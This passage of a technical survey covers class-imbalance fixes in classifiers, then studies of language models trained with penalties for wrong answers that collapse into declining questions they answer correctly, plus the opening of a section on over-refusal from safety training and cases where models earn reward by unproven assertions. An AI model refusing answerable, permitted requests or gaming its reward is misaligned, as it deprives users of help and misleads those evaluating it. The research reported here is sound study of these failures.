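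With weak enough penalties, the classes do not merge at all. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) rules out merging in a closely related model when both penalties equal the same λ and λ is below 1/2. The loss in that paper is a sum over examples instead of an average, so its λ is N times larger than the penalties used here. With 30,000 examples, its limit of 1/2 corresponds to penalties of about 0.000017, and the 0.0005 that merged classes of 250 in the example above corresponds to a λ of 15. The formula agrees with the paper's result, because a λ of 1/2 gives a threshold of at most half an example, and no class can be smaller than that.

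A network that has merged classes cannot tell them apart even on its training data, so high training accuracy on the rare classes rules out merging. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* that ordinary training on imbalanced data easily fitted every training example. Their networks did poorly on rare classes in tests because of overfitting, where a network fits its few rare examples too closely to recognise new ones.

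### Collapsed decisions and collapsed scores

A classifier that labels every case negative may still rank the cases well. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) trained four common tree-based models on two loan datasets, using the standard classification threshold and no adjustment for imbalance. All four models were 87–92% accurate on both datasets, but on the Home Credit data, where about 8% of borrowers defaulted, three of them predicted no defaults.

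| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Recall on defaults | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | Random forest | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.739 |
| Home Credit | XGBoost | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.719 |
| Home Credit | LightGBM | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.713 |
| Home Credit | CatBoost | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.638 |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | 86.9% | 7.2% | 0.718 |
| Lending Club | Random forest | 87.1% | 3.2% | 0.703 |
| Lending Club | CatBoost | 87.0% | 3.2% | 0.655 |
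| Lending Club | LightGBM | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.650 |

These models' ROC areas show that they carry information about default risk, although Tanna and colleagues conclude that they carry essentially none beyond predicting the majority class. XGBoost never predicted a default on Home Credit, yet it gave a random defaulter a higher score than a random non-defaulter about 72% of the time.

In fact, a model with that ranking and perfectly correct probabilities would behave in much the same way. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give a formula for the share of rare cases that the most accurate possible classifier misses, if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. Rearranged for recall, it is

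recall = Φ(d/2 − ln η / d),

where η is the imbalance ratio, d is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Under the same assumption, the ROC area is Φ(d/√2). An area of 0.719 means that d is 0.82. With 8% defaults, η is 11.5 and the recall comes out at 0.5%.

Lowering the cut-off lets the model flag defaulters it had missed. The table shows the effect on 10,000 loans with 800 defaults, first for that model and then for one that gives every borrower the same 8% probability of default.

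| Model | Cut-off | Defaulters flagged, of 800 | Others flagged, of 9,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking intact, ROC area 0.719 | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Ranking intact, ROC area 0.719 | 8% | 527 | 3,136 |
| Same score for everyone | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Same score for everyone | Just under 8% | 800 | 9,200 |

At the lower cut-off, the first model finds two-thirds of the defaulters. It also flags a third of the good borrowers, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error costs. Flagging the same number of people at random would find only 293 defaulters. The second model can only flag everyone or no one, so no cut-off makes it useful. CatBoost's area of 0.638 is between those of the two models. By the same calculation, a cut-off of 8% would find about 60% of the defaulters and flag about 40% of everyone else.

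The first model has a collapsed decision, and the second has a collapsed score. Minority collapse is a collapsed score among the rare classes, so moving a cut-off cannot separate them from one another. A network whose gradients have vanished can also give every input the same score, and rebalancing the data won't fix that.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the cut-off is the cheapest repair, since it needs no retraining and leaves the probabilities as they were. If the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out positive, the costs of the errors determine the best cut-off. Flagging a case with probability p is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The cut-off is therefore

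cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good borrower, the cut-off is 0.1.

The alternative is to try many cut-offs on held-out validation data and keep the best. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, chose the cut-off with the highest validation F1 for four kinds of model on 45 tasks. F1 on the test data rose by 0.059 on average, improving in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and falling in 31. The gain was largest, at 0.120, for imbalance ratios between 15 and 40. Above 100 it was 0.045, probably because the validation data contained too few positives to pick a reliable cut-off. Below 5, F1 fell slightly.

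Thirty of the 45 tasks were synthetic, so the averages may not carry over to real data. Random forests gained more from tuning the cut-off than any other kind of model across the 45 tasks (0.101), but tuning made almost no difference to a random forest (−0.002) on a popular set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were frauds. Musayev also found almost no relationship between how poorly calibrated a model was and how much it gained from tuning (a correlation of −0.09), so trying the new cut-off is a better guide to whether tuning will help than measuring calibration first. The ROC area does need checking beforehand, because tuning the cut-off for F1 when the score is constant produces a classifier that labels everything positive.

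### Starting the output at the base rate

Setting the last layer's bias before training avoids the early fall in a network's output from 0.5 to the base rate. For two classes, a bias of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the base rate, makes the output start at the base rate. If the base rate is 1%, the bias is −4.60. With more classes, each class's bias is the logarithm of its base rate. The last layer's weights should start near zero so that they have little effect on the initial output.

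Starting at an output of 0.01 instead of 0.5 balances the first gradients. At 0.5, the common class contributes 99 times as much to the gradient as the rare one. At 0.01, each healthy patient contributes 0.01 and each ill one contributes 0.99 in the opposite direction, so the totals are equal when there are 99 healthy patients for each ill one. In the notation above, C starts near 1 instead of 99, provided that the two classes have features of similar size. The gradient of the rare class is as noisy as before, because each mini-batch still contains few rare examples.

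Setting the initial bias this way changes the starting point but not the loss, so it does not distort the probabilities that training aims for. It also does not directly raise recall, because the network still begins by classifying every patient as negative and has to learn which ones are positive. If class weights or resampling give the two classes equal influence, the matching bias is zero, and a bias of −4.60 would make the initial predictions too low.

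### Weighting the classes

Class weights multiply the loss on each rare example by some number w, often the imbalance ratio. This makes the classes' gradients more equal throughout training, but it also changes what the network learns to output. Where the true probability is p, the output that minimises the weighted cross-entropy is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 99, a true probability of 1% becomes 50% and one of 10% becomes 92%. The order of the cases stays the same. Labelling a case positive when q is above 50% is equivalent to using the true probability with a cut-off of 1/(1 + w), here 1%. For a model that fits its loss perfectly, class weights therefore do the same job as a lower threshold and spoil the probabilities as well. Solving for p repairs them:

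p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

Real models don't fit perfectly, so class weights can also affect what they learn. In Musayev's tests, class weights did not add much to the gain from tuning the cut-off. Across the three kinds of model that could use class weights, tuning the cut-off alone raised F1 by about 0.067 on average, while tuning it and adding class weights raised F1 by 0.055. Both averages leave out the neural networks, for which the software did not offer class weights.

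The damage to calibration varies between models. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for two kinds of tree model on five datasets. Class weights raised it only from 0.052 to 0.058. Liu infers that the harm comes from altering the data, not from reweighting the loss. The formula for q shows that this can't be true of every model, but it may be true of deep trees, which can fit their training data almost regardless of the weights. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of faults in a space launcher, found that class weights and other corrections for imbalance worsened calibration. Moving the threshold gave the best classification and left calibration unchanged.

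### Resampling the data

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Oversampling repeats rare examples, and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE creates new rare examples by interpolating between neighbouring real ones. All three methods should be applied only to the training data, after the test data have been set aside.

Repeating each rare example w times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of w, so it shifts the probabilities by the same formula. Keeping only a fraction s of the common examples is equivalent to setting w = 1/s. The correction for p works for both methods, but Liu found that it fails for SMOTE, because its synthetic examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

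Liu found that calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most imbalanced dataset, which had 34 positives among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample also had equal numbers of each class, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of too little data and the wrong base rate.

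Platt scaling can restore calibration by using held-out data to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities. After SMOTE, it cut the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, but it also lowered F1 from 0.546 to 0.511, below the 0.530 of the untreated models. This drop would be expected if SMOTE had raised F1 mainly by pushing more scores above 50%, since recalibration pushes them back down. A recalibrated model needs a new cut-off too.

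Part of the benefit reported for SMOTE often comes from a shift in the classification threshold. Musayev tuned the threshold both with and without SMOTE, which makes it possible to separate the effect of SMOTE from the effect of the shift.

| Model | F1 gain, threshold alone | F1 gain, SMOTE and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
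| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |

SMOTE improved on the threshold alone by 0.017 on average. The entire gain came from the neural networks, and the other three kinds of model did better without SMOTE. Gradient competition is a plausible reason, because the networks trained on mini-batches and SMOTE added more examples of the rare class to them. The networks also used early stopping, which ends training when validation results stop improving and may have ended some runs during the initial drop.

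Gittlin's results for tree models are similar. On a credit-card default dataset, choosing new thresholds raised XGBoost's balanced accuracy from 0.648 to 0.692. After SMOTE, the same step raised it only from 0.654 to 0.663. The imbalance was mild, at 22% defaults. The method also used separate thresholds for men and women, which may account for part of the gain.

Resampling is easier to justify for minority collapse, which changing the decision threshold can't fix. Fang and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, repeating each rare example w times has the same effect as having w times as many rare examples. In the example with ten classes, repeating each rare example 23 times gives every class 5,750 examples. The larger dataset raises the merging threshold from 250 to 918, but all ten classes are above it.

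Their experiments on clothing images had 6 examples in each rare class and 6,000 in each common one. With five common classes, oversampling raised test accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57% in one network and from 34% to 53% in another. With seven common classes, the second network improved only from 5.5% to 8.1%. They tried repeating the rare examples up to 1,000 times, but 1,000 repetitions never gave the best test accuracy. Repetition can stop the classes from merging, but it gives the network no new examples of the rare classes to learn from.

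### Tuning ordinary training

The repair that takes the most compute is searching for better training settings without changing the loss or the data, because it requires many runs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the batch size, data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), label smoothing and other standard settings. They used the same tuned routine for ordinary training and for the specialised methods. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, accuracy on balanced test sets was as follows:

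| Method | 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 47.7% |
| Class weights | 81.8% | 42.1% |
| Resampling | 82.1% | 42.8% |
| Focal loss | 83.2% | 47.1% |

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. On a melanoma dataset, the four methods scored between 94.7 and 95.1, a difference within the noise.

These results seem to conflict with the large gains from oversampling in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but the conditions were very different. The rarest class in the CIFAR-10 test had about 50 images, compared with 6 in theirs, and the tuned routine already included strong measures against overfitting. Class weights and resampling make a network fit its few rare examples more closely, which helps little once it fits them all.

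Studies also differ on the best batch size. Francazi and colleagues' analysis favours large batches, because the rare class's gradient is less noisy in them. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got higher final accuracy from small batches on highly imbalanced data, even though many of those batches contained no rare examples. Both results can be right, because the first concerns the start of training and the second concerns the end. Large or balanced batches may help a network that has not begun to learn the rare class, and small batches may help it generalise if training runs long enough.

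Accuracy on the rare classes rose with network size up to about 20 million parameters and then declined, whereas accuracy on balanced data kept rising.

Ordinary training moves a model's outputs toward the true probabilities, but some of the tuned settings move them away. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, label smoothing changes the targets from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95. The output that minimizes the loss for a case with a true probability of 1% is then 5.9%. The change is small for a common class but a sixfold overestimate for a rare one, so a cut-off calculated from misclassification costs would flag far too many cases unless someone recalibrates the model first.

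## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Like a classifier's cut-off, a language model's threshold for declining a question can be based on how bad each outcome is. The designer decides how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a rational model would then answer only when its chance of being right is high enough. When the same rule is used as a training reward, though, the model can learn to decline every question, including those it would get right.

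### The rule and its threshold

Many benchmarks and training set-ups give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring is part of the reason language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, and proposed penalising errors. The usual penalty scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this penalty scheme has spread from evaluation into reinforcement learning.

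If the model's answer to a question is correct with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability q of being right then scores better on average by answering than by abstaining when q is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold that goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 4.5 it is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. At the higher penalty, an answer that is right 90% of the time scores +0.45 on average, and one that is right 70% of the time scores −0.65.

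Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does little to make models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models of the time with prompts that explicitly allowed them to abstain and warned of severe penalties. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. This is a reason to put the penalty into training.

Suppose a training set contains 80 hard questions that the model gets right 25% of the time and 20 easy ones that it gets right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, three policies would score as follows.

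| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 39 | 61 | −2.355 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 19 | 1 | +0.145 |

Always abstaining is far better here than answering every question, though it is not the best policy, and it does not require knowing which questions are easy.

### How the gate closes

In Che and colleagues' analysis, a gate decides whether the model answers. The gate has a raw score v, and the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A question's average reward is then σ(v) · m, and training moves v in proportion to the slope of that reward, which is

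σ′(v) · m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. It is 0.09 for a model that answers 90% of the time and about 0.0001 for one that answers 0.01% of the time. A model that rarely answers therefore learns very little from the reward.

Researchers already knew this much. What Che and colleagues added concerns the KL anchor, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which many practitioners rely on to prevent drift of this kind. If v₀ is the gate's starting score and β the anchor's strength, the total push on the gate is

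σ′(v) · [ m − β(v − v₀) ].

The same factor multiplies both terms. As the gate closes, the reward gradient and the anchor's pull back towards the starting model shrink together.

Suppose all 100 questions in the example share one gate, which starts with a 90% probability of answering, and β is 0.01. The average value of m is −2.355, so the gate starts to close. When the answer probability has dropped to one in ten thousand, v has fallen by 11.4 and the anchor contributes +0.114 inside the brackets, about a twentieth of the amount needed to stop the fall. The two terms balance only at an answer probability of about 10⁻¹⁰¹.

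The KL penalty also does little to discourage constant abstention. Going from answering 90% of questions to answering none adds ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats of KL. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.023, while the average reward improves by 2.12. Che and colleagues made the same comparison in a model they calibrated to published benchmark results. For a starting model that answers 88% of questions, constant abstention scored better than the starting model's behavior for any β below 0.116. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

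An entropy bonus, a common addition that rewards varied outputs, doesn't help either, because its gradient carries the same shrinking factor. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the answer probability approaches zero. This keeps the answer rate roughly proportional to β. Standard chatbot training uses the unreversed penalty.

### The conditions for collapse

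This collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which means the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ). In the example, average accuracy is 39% and the threshold is 82%.

The questions also have to share a gate whose input has a limited range. If each question had its own gate, the anchor and the reward would balance at v = v₀ + m/β. With β at 0.01, an easy question's gate would settle at 2.2 + 72.5 and a hard one's at 2.2 − 312.5, so the model would answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, which is what the rule is meant to produce. With a shared gate, the model declines the easy questions too, because the hard ones close the gate.

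Finally, the model has to be able to abstain during training. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, removing any one of these three conditions prevents the collapse.

Their shared gate is somewhat more flexible than the single number in the example, because it can score easy questions higher than hard ones through a weight on an internal confidence signal. But that weight learns from the answers the model still gives, and once these are rare, it grows only with the logarithm of training time. The gate therefore stays closed for a very long time, but not permanently. In one of their simulations with λ = 4.5, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time. A model that always takes its more probable option began to answer again only after more than 30,000 units. When the confidence signal was weaker, the model had not recovered after ten million.

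### Why the reward curve looks healthy

The average reward rises towards zero throughout the collapse because the model gives fewer wrong answers. When the answer probability p is small, σ′(v) is about p, so by the equations above v falls at a rate of about |m|p. Since p is then about e^v, p falls at a rate of about |m|p². At training time t, p is therefore about 1/(|m|t), and the average reward is about −1/t.

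In the example, the average reward rises from −2.12 to about −0.01 after 100 units of time, when the model answers 0.4% of questions. The best policy would earn +0.145, which is hard to distinguish from −0.01 on a chart whose axis starts at −2. For the more flexible gate, Che and colleagues proved that, under some conditions that one can check from a run's logs, the shortfall below zero stays between a constant times 1/(t log² t) and a constant times 1/t for most of the plateau. In simulation, changing β by a factor of 100 barely changed the curve.

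### How GRPO changes the penalty

The derivation so far assumes the plain policy gradient. GRPO speeds up the early collapse, and it also changes the rule because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

Suppose a wrong answer earns −4.5, a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If seven of eight sampled replies abstain and one is wrong, the group's mean reward is −0.5625 and its standard deviation is 1.488, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If the one answer is correct instead, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331 and the advantage is +2.65. When only one of G replies answers, its advantage is ±√(G − 1), whatever the size of the reward. Errors therefore count the same as successes once answers are this rare, even though the designer weighted errors 4.5 times as heavily.

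The learned threshold in this regime is therefore 1/2 instead of 0.818. On a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, it loses 0.65 per answer on average under the rule, yet training pushes it to answer more often. When answers are common, training pushes the model to answer that question less often, as the designer intended. If each question had its own gate, these two effects would balance where the model answers roughly once per group. The group size, not λ, would then determine how often the model abstains on questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time.

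Even with the lower threshold, the average update still pushes the shared gate in the example towards abstaining, because only 39% of the answers are correct. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the penalty intact. In the same two groups, the advantages would be −3.94 and +0.875.

Once the model rarely answers, most groups are degenerate. If it answers with probability 0.001, all eight replies abstain in 99.2% of groups. A common response is to discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Che and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the reward's expected contribution to the gradient per sampled reply. The discarded groups contributed nothing, so removing them makes each update larger but requires proportionally more sampling.

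Resampling makes the collapse happen in fewer optimiser steps. It also weakens the anchor, which acts once per step, by a factor of about 125 in this example. Real systems cap the number of resampling attempts, so such a run eventually fails to fill its batches and stalls. Only a change to the reward or to how advantages are computed can repair the collapse.

### The collapse in real language models

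To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions from two public datasets. On four-fifths of the training questions, the model was right only 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer each question. They computed advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's change to the penalty could not cause a collapse.

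They then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median answer probability on these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

When the researchers forced the model to answer, its accuracy on the same questions stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 throughout training, so it had not forgotten the answers. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at several points in training. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they could show with 95% confidence that accuracy was above the 82% threshold at every one of those points, so answering would have earned the model more reward on average than saying it did not know.

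A control run showed that the hard questions caused the collapse. It used the same data, random numbers and KL anchor, but left out the reward from the hard questions. Its median answer probability on the easy questions was 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the measured reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

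The 7-billion-parameter version of the model began more cautiously. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its gate also collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model began answering again. The median on the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many of them. This matches the predicted late escape, but it comes from one run, and none of the smaller models escaped within 8,000 steps.

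The researchers tested the predictions about GRPO in a simpler experiment, in which they froze the language model and trained only a four-parameter gate on top of it. The theory predicts that GRPO's behaviour changes when there is about one answer per group, so larger groups should lower the answer rate at which the change happens. Going from groups of 64 to groups of 256 lowered that rate by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Below that rate, changing λ made no difference.

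These results are limited because the researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose, tested two models from the same family, and made every refusal a single symbol at the start. Their proof for models that write text assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary transformer, although the transformers in the experiments still collapsed.

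### Which penalties are safe

If a model answers correctly with probability p on average, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of

λ* = p/(1 − p).

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with penalties above and below the critical penalty. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model could end its working with "I don't know" instead of a number. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and its accuracy was 70.1%, which gives a critical penalty of 2.34.

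| Penalty | Relative to λ* | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It abstained at the end of a worked answer, so collapse doesn't depend on a refusal symbol at the start.

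The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty would have been expected to collapse if accuracy had stayed at 70%. But the model was also learning mathematics, and its accuracy on the questions it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps. Selective abstention can't account for most of that rise, because accuracy rose similarly in the low-penalty runs, where the model answered nearly everything. In the two runs at the highest penalty, accuracy reached 77% and 80%, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving answers and disappearing ones. Only one abstention run supports the favourable outcome, though they found the same pattern repeatedly on logic puzzles.

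The race is a reason to start with a mild penalty and raise it once accuracy has passed the level that the harsher one requires, as with the small initial collision penalty for the self-driving car. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this order on the logic puzzles, where a model could easily earn reward by asserting without proof that a statement followed from a set of rules. A model trained on the harsh reward from the start fell to giving the honest verdict in 4–15% of the cases where the statement didn't follow. After a first phase that rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the rate stayed at 67% or above in three runs. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

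The critical penalty varies between models, so the same abstention reward can have opposite effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know". The fourth column below shows the average reward each model would earn, based on its answers before training. The second column shows what it would earn by always abstaining.

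| Model | Reward for abstaining | Abstained after training | Starting model's average reward | Correct / wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 0% | −0.07 | 49% / 51% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 7% | −0.05 | 46% / 46% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 78% | −0.04 | 15% / 6% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 100% | −0.02 | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 0% | +0.34 | 61% / 39% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 6.5% | +0.36 | 60% / 33% |
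| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 16% | +0.38 | 56% / 27% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 41% | +0.40 | 48% / 10% |

Always abstaining earns more reward than the starting model only for Granite at abstention rewards of 0 and 0.3, and in those two runs Granite stopped answering most questions. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen abstained on 41% and got 82% of its remaining answers right, up from 71% before training. At 0, Granite did not collapse completely, and 15 of every 21 answers it gave were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

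Comparing average rewards doesn't predict the outcome of every run. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite after teaching it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. With an abstention reward of 0.1, it ended up abstaining on only 5% of questions, although constant abstention would have scored higher. A policy also has to sample an abstention before the reward can make it more common. On open-ended mathematics problems, a Granite model without such preparation hardly ever abstained at the start, and reinforcement learning did not teach it to.

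Teaching abstention first can also make a model abstain too often. After the same preparation on the mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 44% of them when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and on 96% when it was 0. Another version learned to abstain on a random 30% of the medical questions before reinforcement learning. With a reward of 0, it then abstained on 73%, and only about half of its remaining answers were right, so it had not learned which questions to abstain on.

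### Models that learned to abstain selectively

The rule has also worked. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and a penalty of 1. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so constant abstention scores 0. Coverage is the sum of the two percentages. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on four question-answering benchmarks, with retrieved documents.

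| Benchmark | Coverage before | Coverage after | Correct before | Correct after | Truthfulness before | Truthfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 92% | 76% | 48.8% | 56.6% | 5.3 | 37.2 |
| Natural Questions | 96% | 79% | 44.9% | 53.7% | −5.8 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA | 94% | 67% | 44.6% | 52.3% | −4.4 | 37.4 |
| MuSiQue | 86% | 31% | 12.5% | 15.0% | −60.5 | −0.9 |

On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Correct answers rose on all four benchmarks, and the model abstained most on MuSiQue, where it could answer the smallest share of questions. A collapsed model would have abstained at about the same rate on every benchmark. The model's MuSiQue score is still slightly worse than constant abstention would get, so the answers it did give there brought no net benefit.

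Wei and colleagues also found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one correct answer. With a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, abstention soon disappeared because it earned the same reward as a wrong answer.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modifies this method by adjusting the incentive to abstain for each question. It estimates the model's accuracy p̂ from the sampled replies that attempt an answer, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. An abstention's advantage therefore falls by 0.5 if three of four attempts are correct, and rises by 0.5 if only one is. Applying the same adjustment to the reward instead lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points, because it also changed the group's mean and standard deviation,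 which weakened the signal from correct answers.

On AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, TIAR had a higher F1 for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, with similar accuracy. This is weak evidence that TIAR is better, because each result comes from a single training run. Neither method made the model refuse everything. But TIAR does not help once a model has collapsed. If all eight replies are abstentions, there are no attempts from which to estimate p̂, and Pan and colleagues make no adjustment.

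Che and colleagues consider these successes consistent with their theory. Both methods use λ = 1, and at that value GRPO's change to the penalty has no effect. Che and colleagues also suggest that curated training questions or retrieved documents may make the models accurate enough for answering every question to be worthwhile. They note that a rising average reward can't rule out a collapse, because the reward also rises during one.

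Retrieval is a plausible explanation for the CRAG result in the table, where the starting model already scored above zero. It is less convincing for the runs without retrieved documents. Llama went from −4.4 to +22.4 on CRAG with a coverage of 55%, and Qwen2.5-7B went from −17.4 to +16.2 with a coverage of 34%. These runs did not collapse either, since a collapsing model approaches zero from below and both finished well above it. Llama started close enough to break-even for its answers to improve before it learned to always abstain, but Qwen started well short of it. Perhaps these models could already distinguish questions well enough that learning to abstain on the hard ones did not make them abstain on the rest, but none of the experiments tested this.

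### Training a confidence report instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score from the earlier metrics. For an answer that is correct with probability q, its slope with respect to c is 2(q − c). This slope pushes c towards q and has no factor that goes to zero when the model is cautious. After training, the system shows an answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). If the designer changes λ later, only this cut-off has to move.

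The bonus α for correct answers is necessary. Without it, a model that reports its confidence perfectly gets an average reward of 1 − q + q² on a question it answers correctly with probability q. That is 0.79 for a question it gets right 30% of the time and 1 for a question it always gets wrong, so it could raise its reward by giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. With α = 2, the averages become 1.39 and 1, so the model gets more reward for the question it sometimes gets right. Any α above 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

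Applying the threshold during training brings the problem back. When the researchers made the score constant for every confidence below a threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence fell to 0.7499 and stayed there.

Simulations with λ = 4.5 compared this method with the ordinary rule at three levels of self-knowledge, meaning how well the model's internal signal separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

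| Self-knowledge | Best possible coverage | Coverage with abstention as an action | Coverage with a confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

They also trained the language models this way, on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the squared error of its reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05, in a single run.

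In these experiments, a small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the question. In the smaller model, the quality of this layer limited coverage more than the training method did. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words, and they cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. The method also needs a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers limit their claims to grading by a program, because a language model judge may give credit for vague answers, which would distort the confidence that training produces.

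## Safety training that ends in refusing harmless requests

Penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to decline every question, and so can safety training. Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse requests that it could fulfil but shouldn't, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses everything handles all of these requests correctly and makes mistakes only on harmless ones. If the training set contains no harmless requests, neither the loss nor the reward penalizes refusing everything. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal.

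### Why one refusal can earn full reward

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used a simple safety reward. A moderation tool reads the model's answer and gives it a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for each of several topics, such as violence or harassment. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

r = 1 if m < 0.1, and r = 1 − m otherwise.

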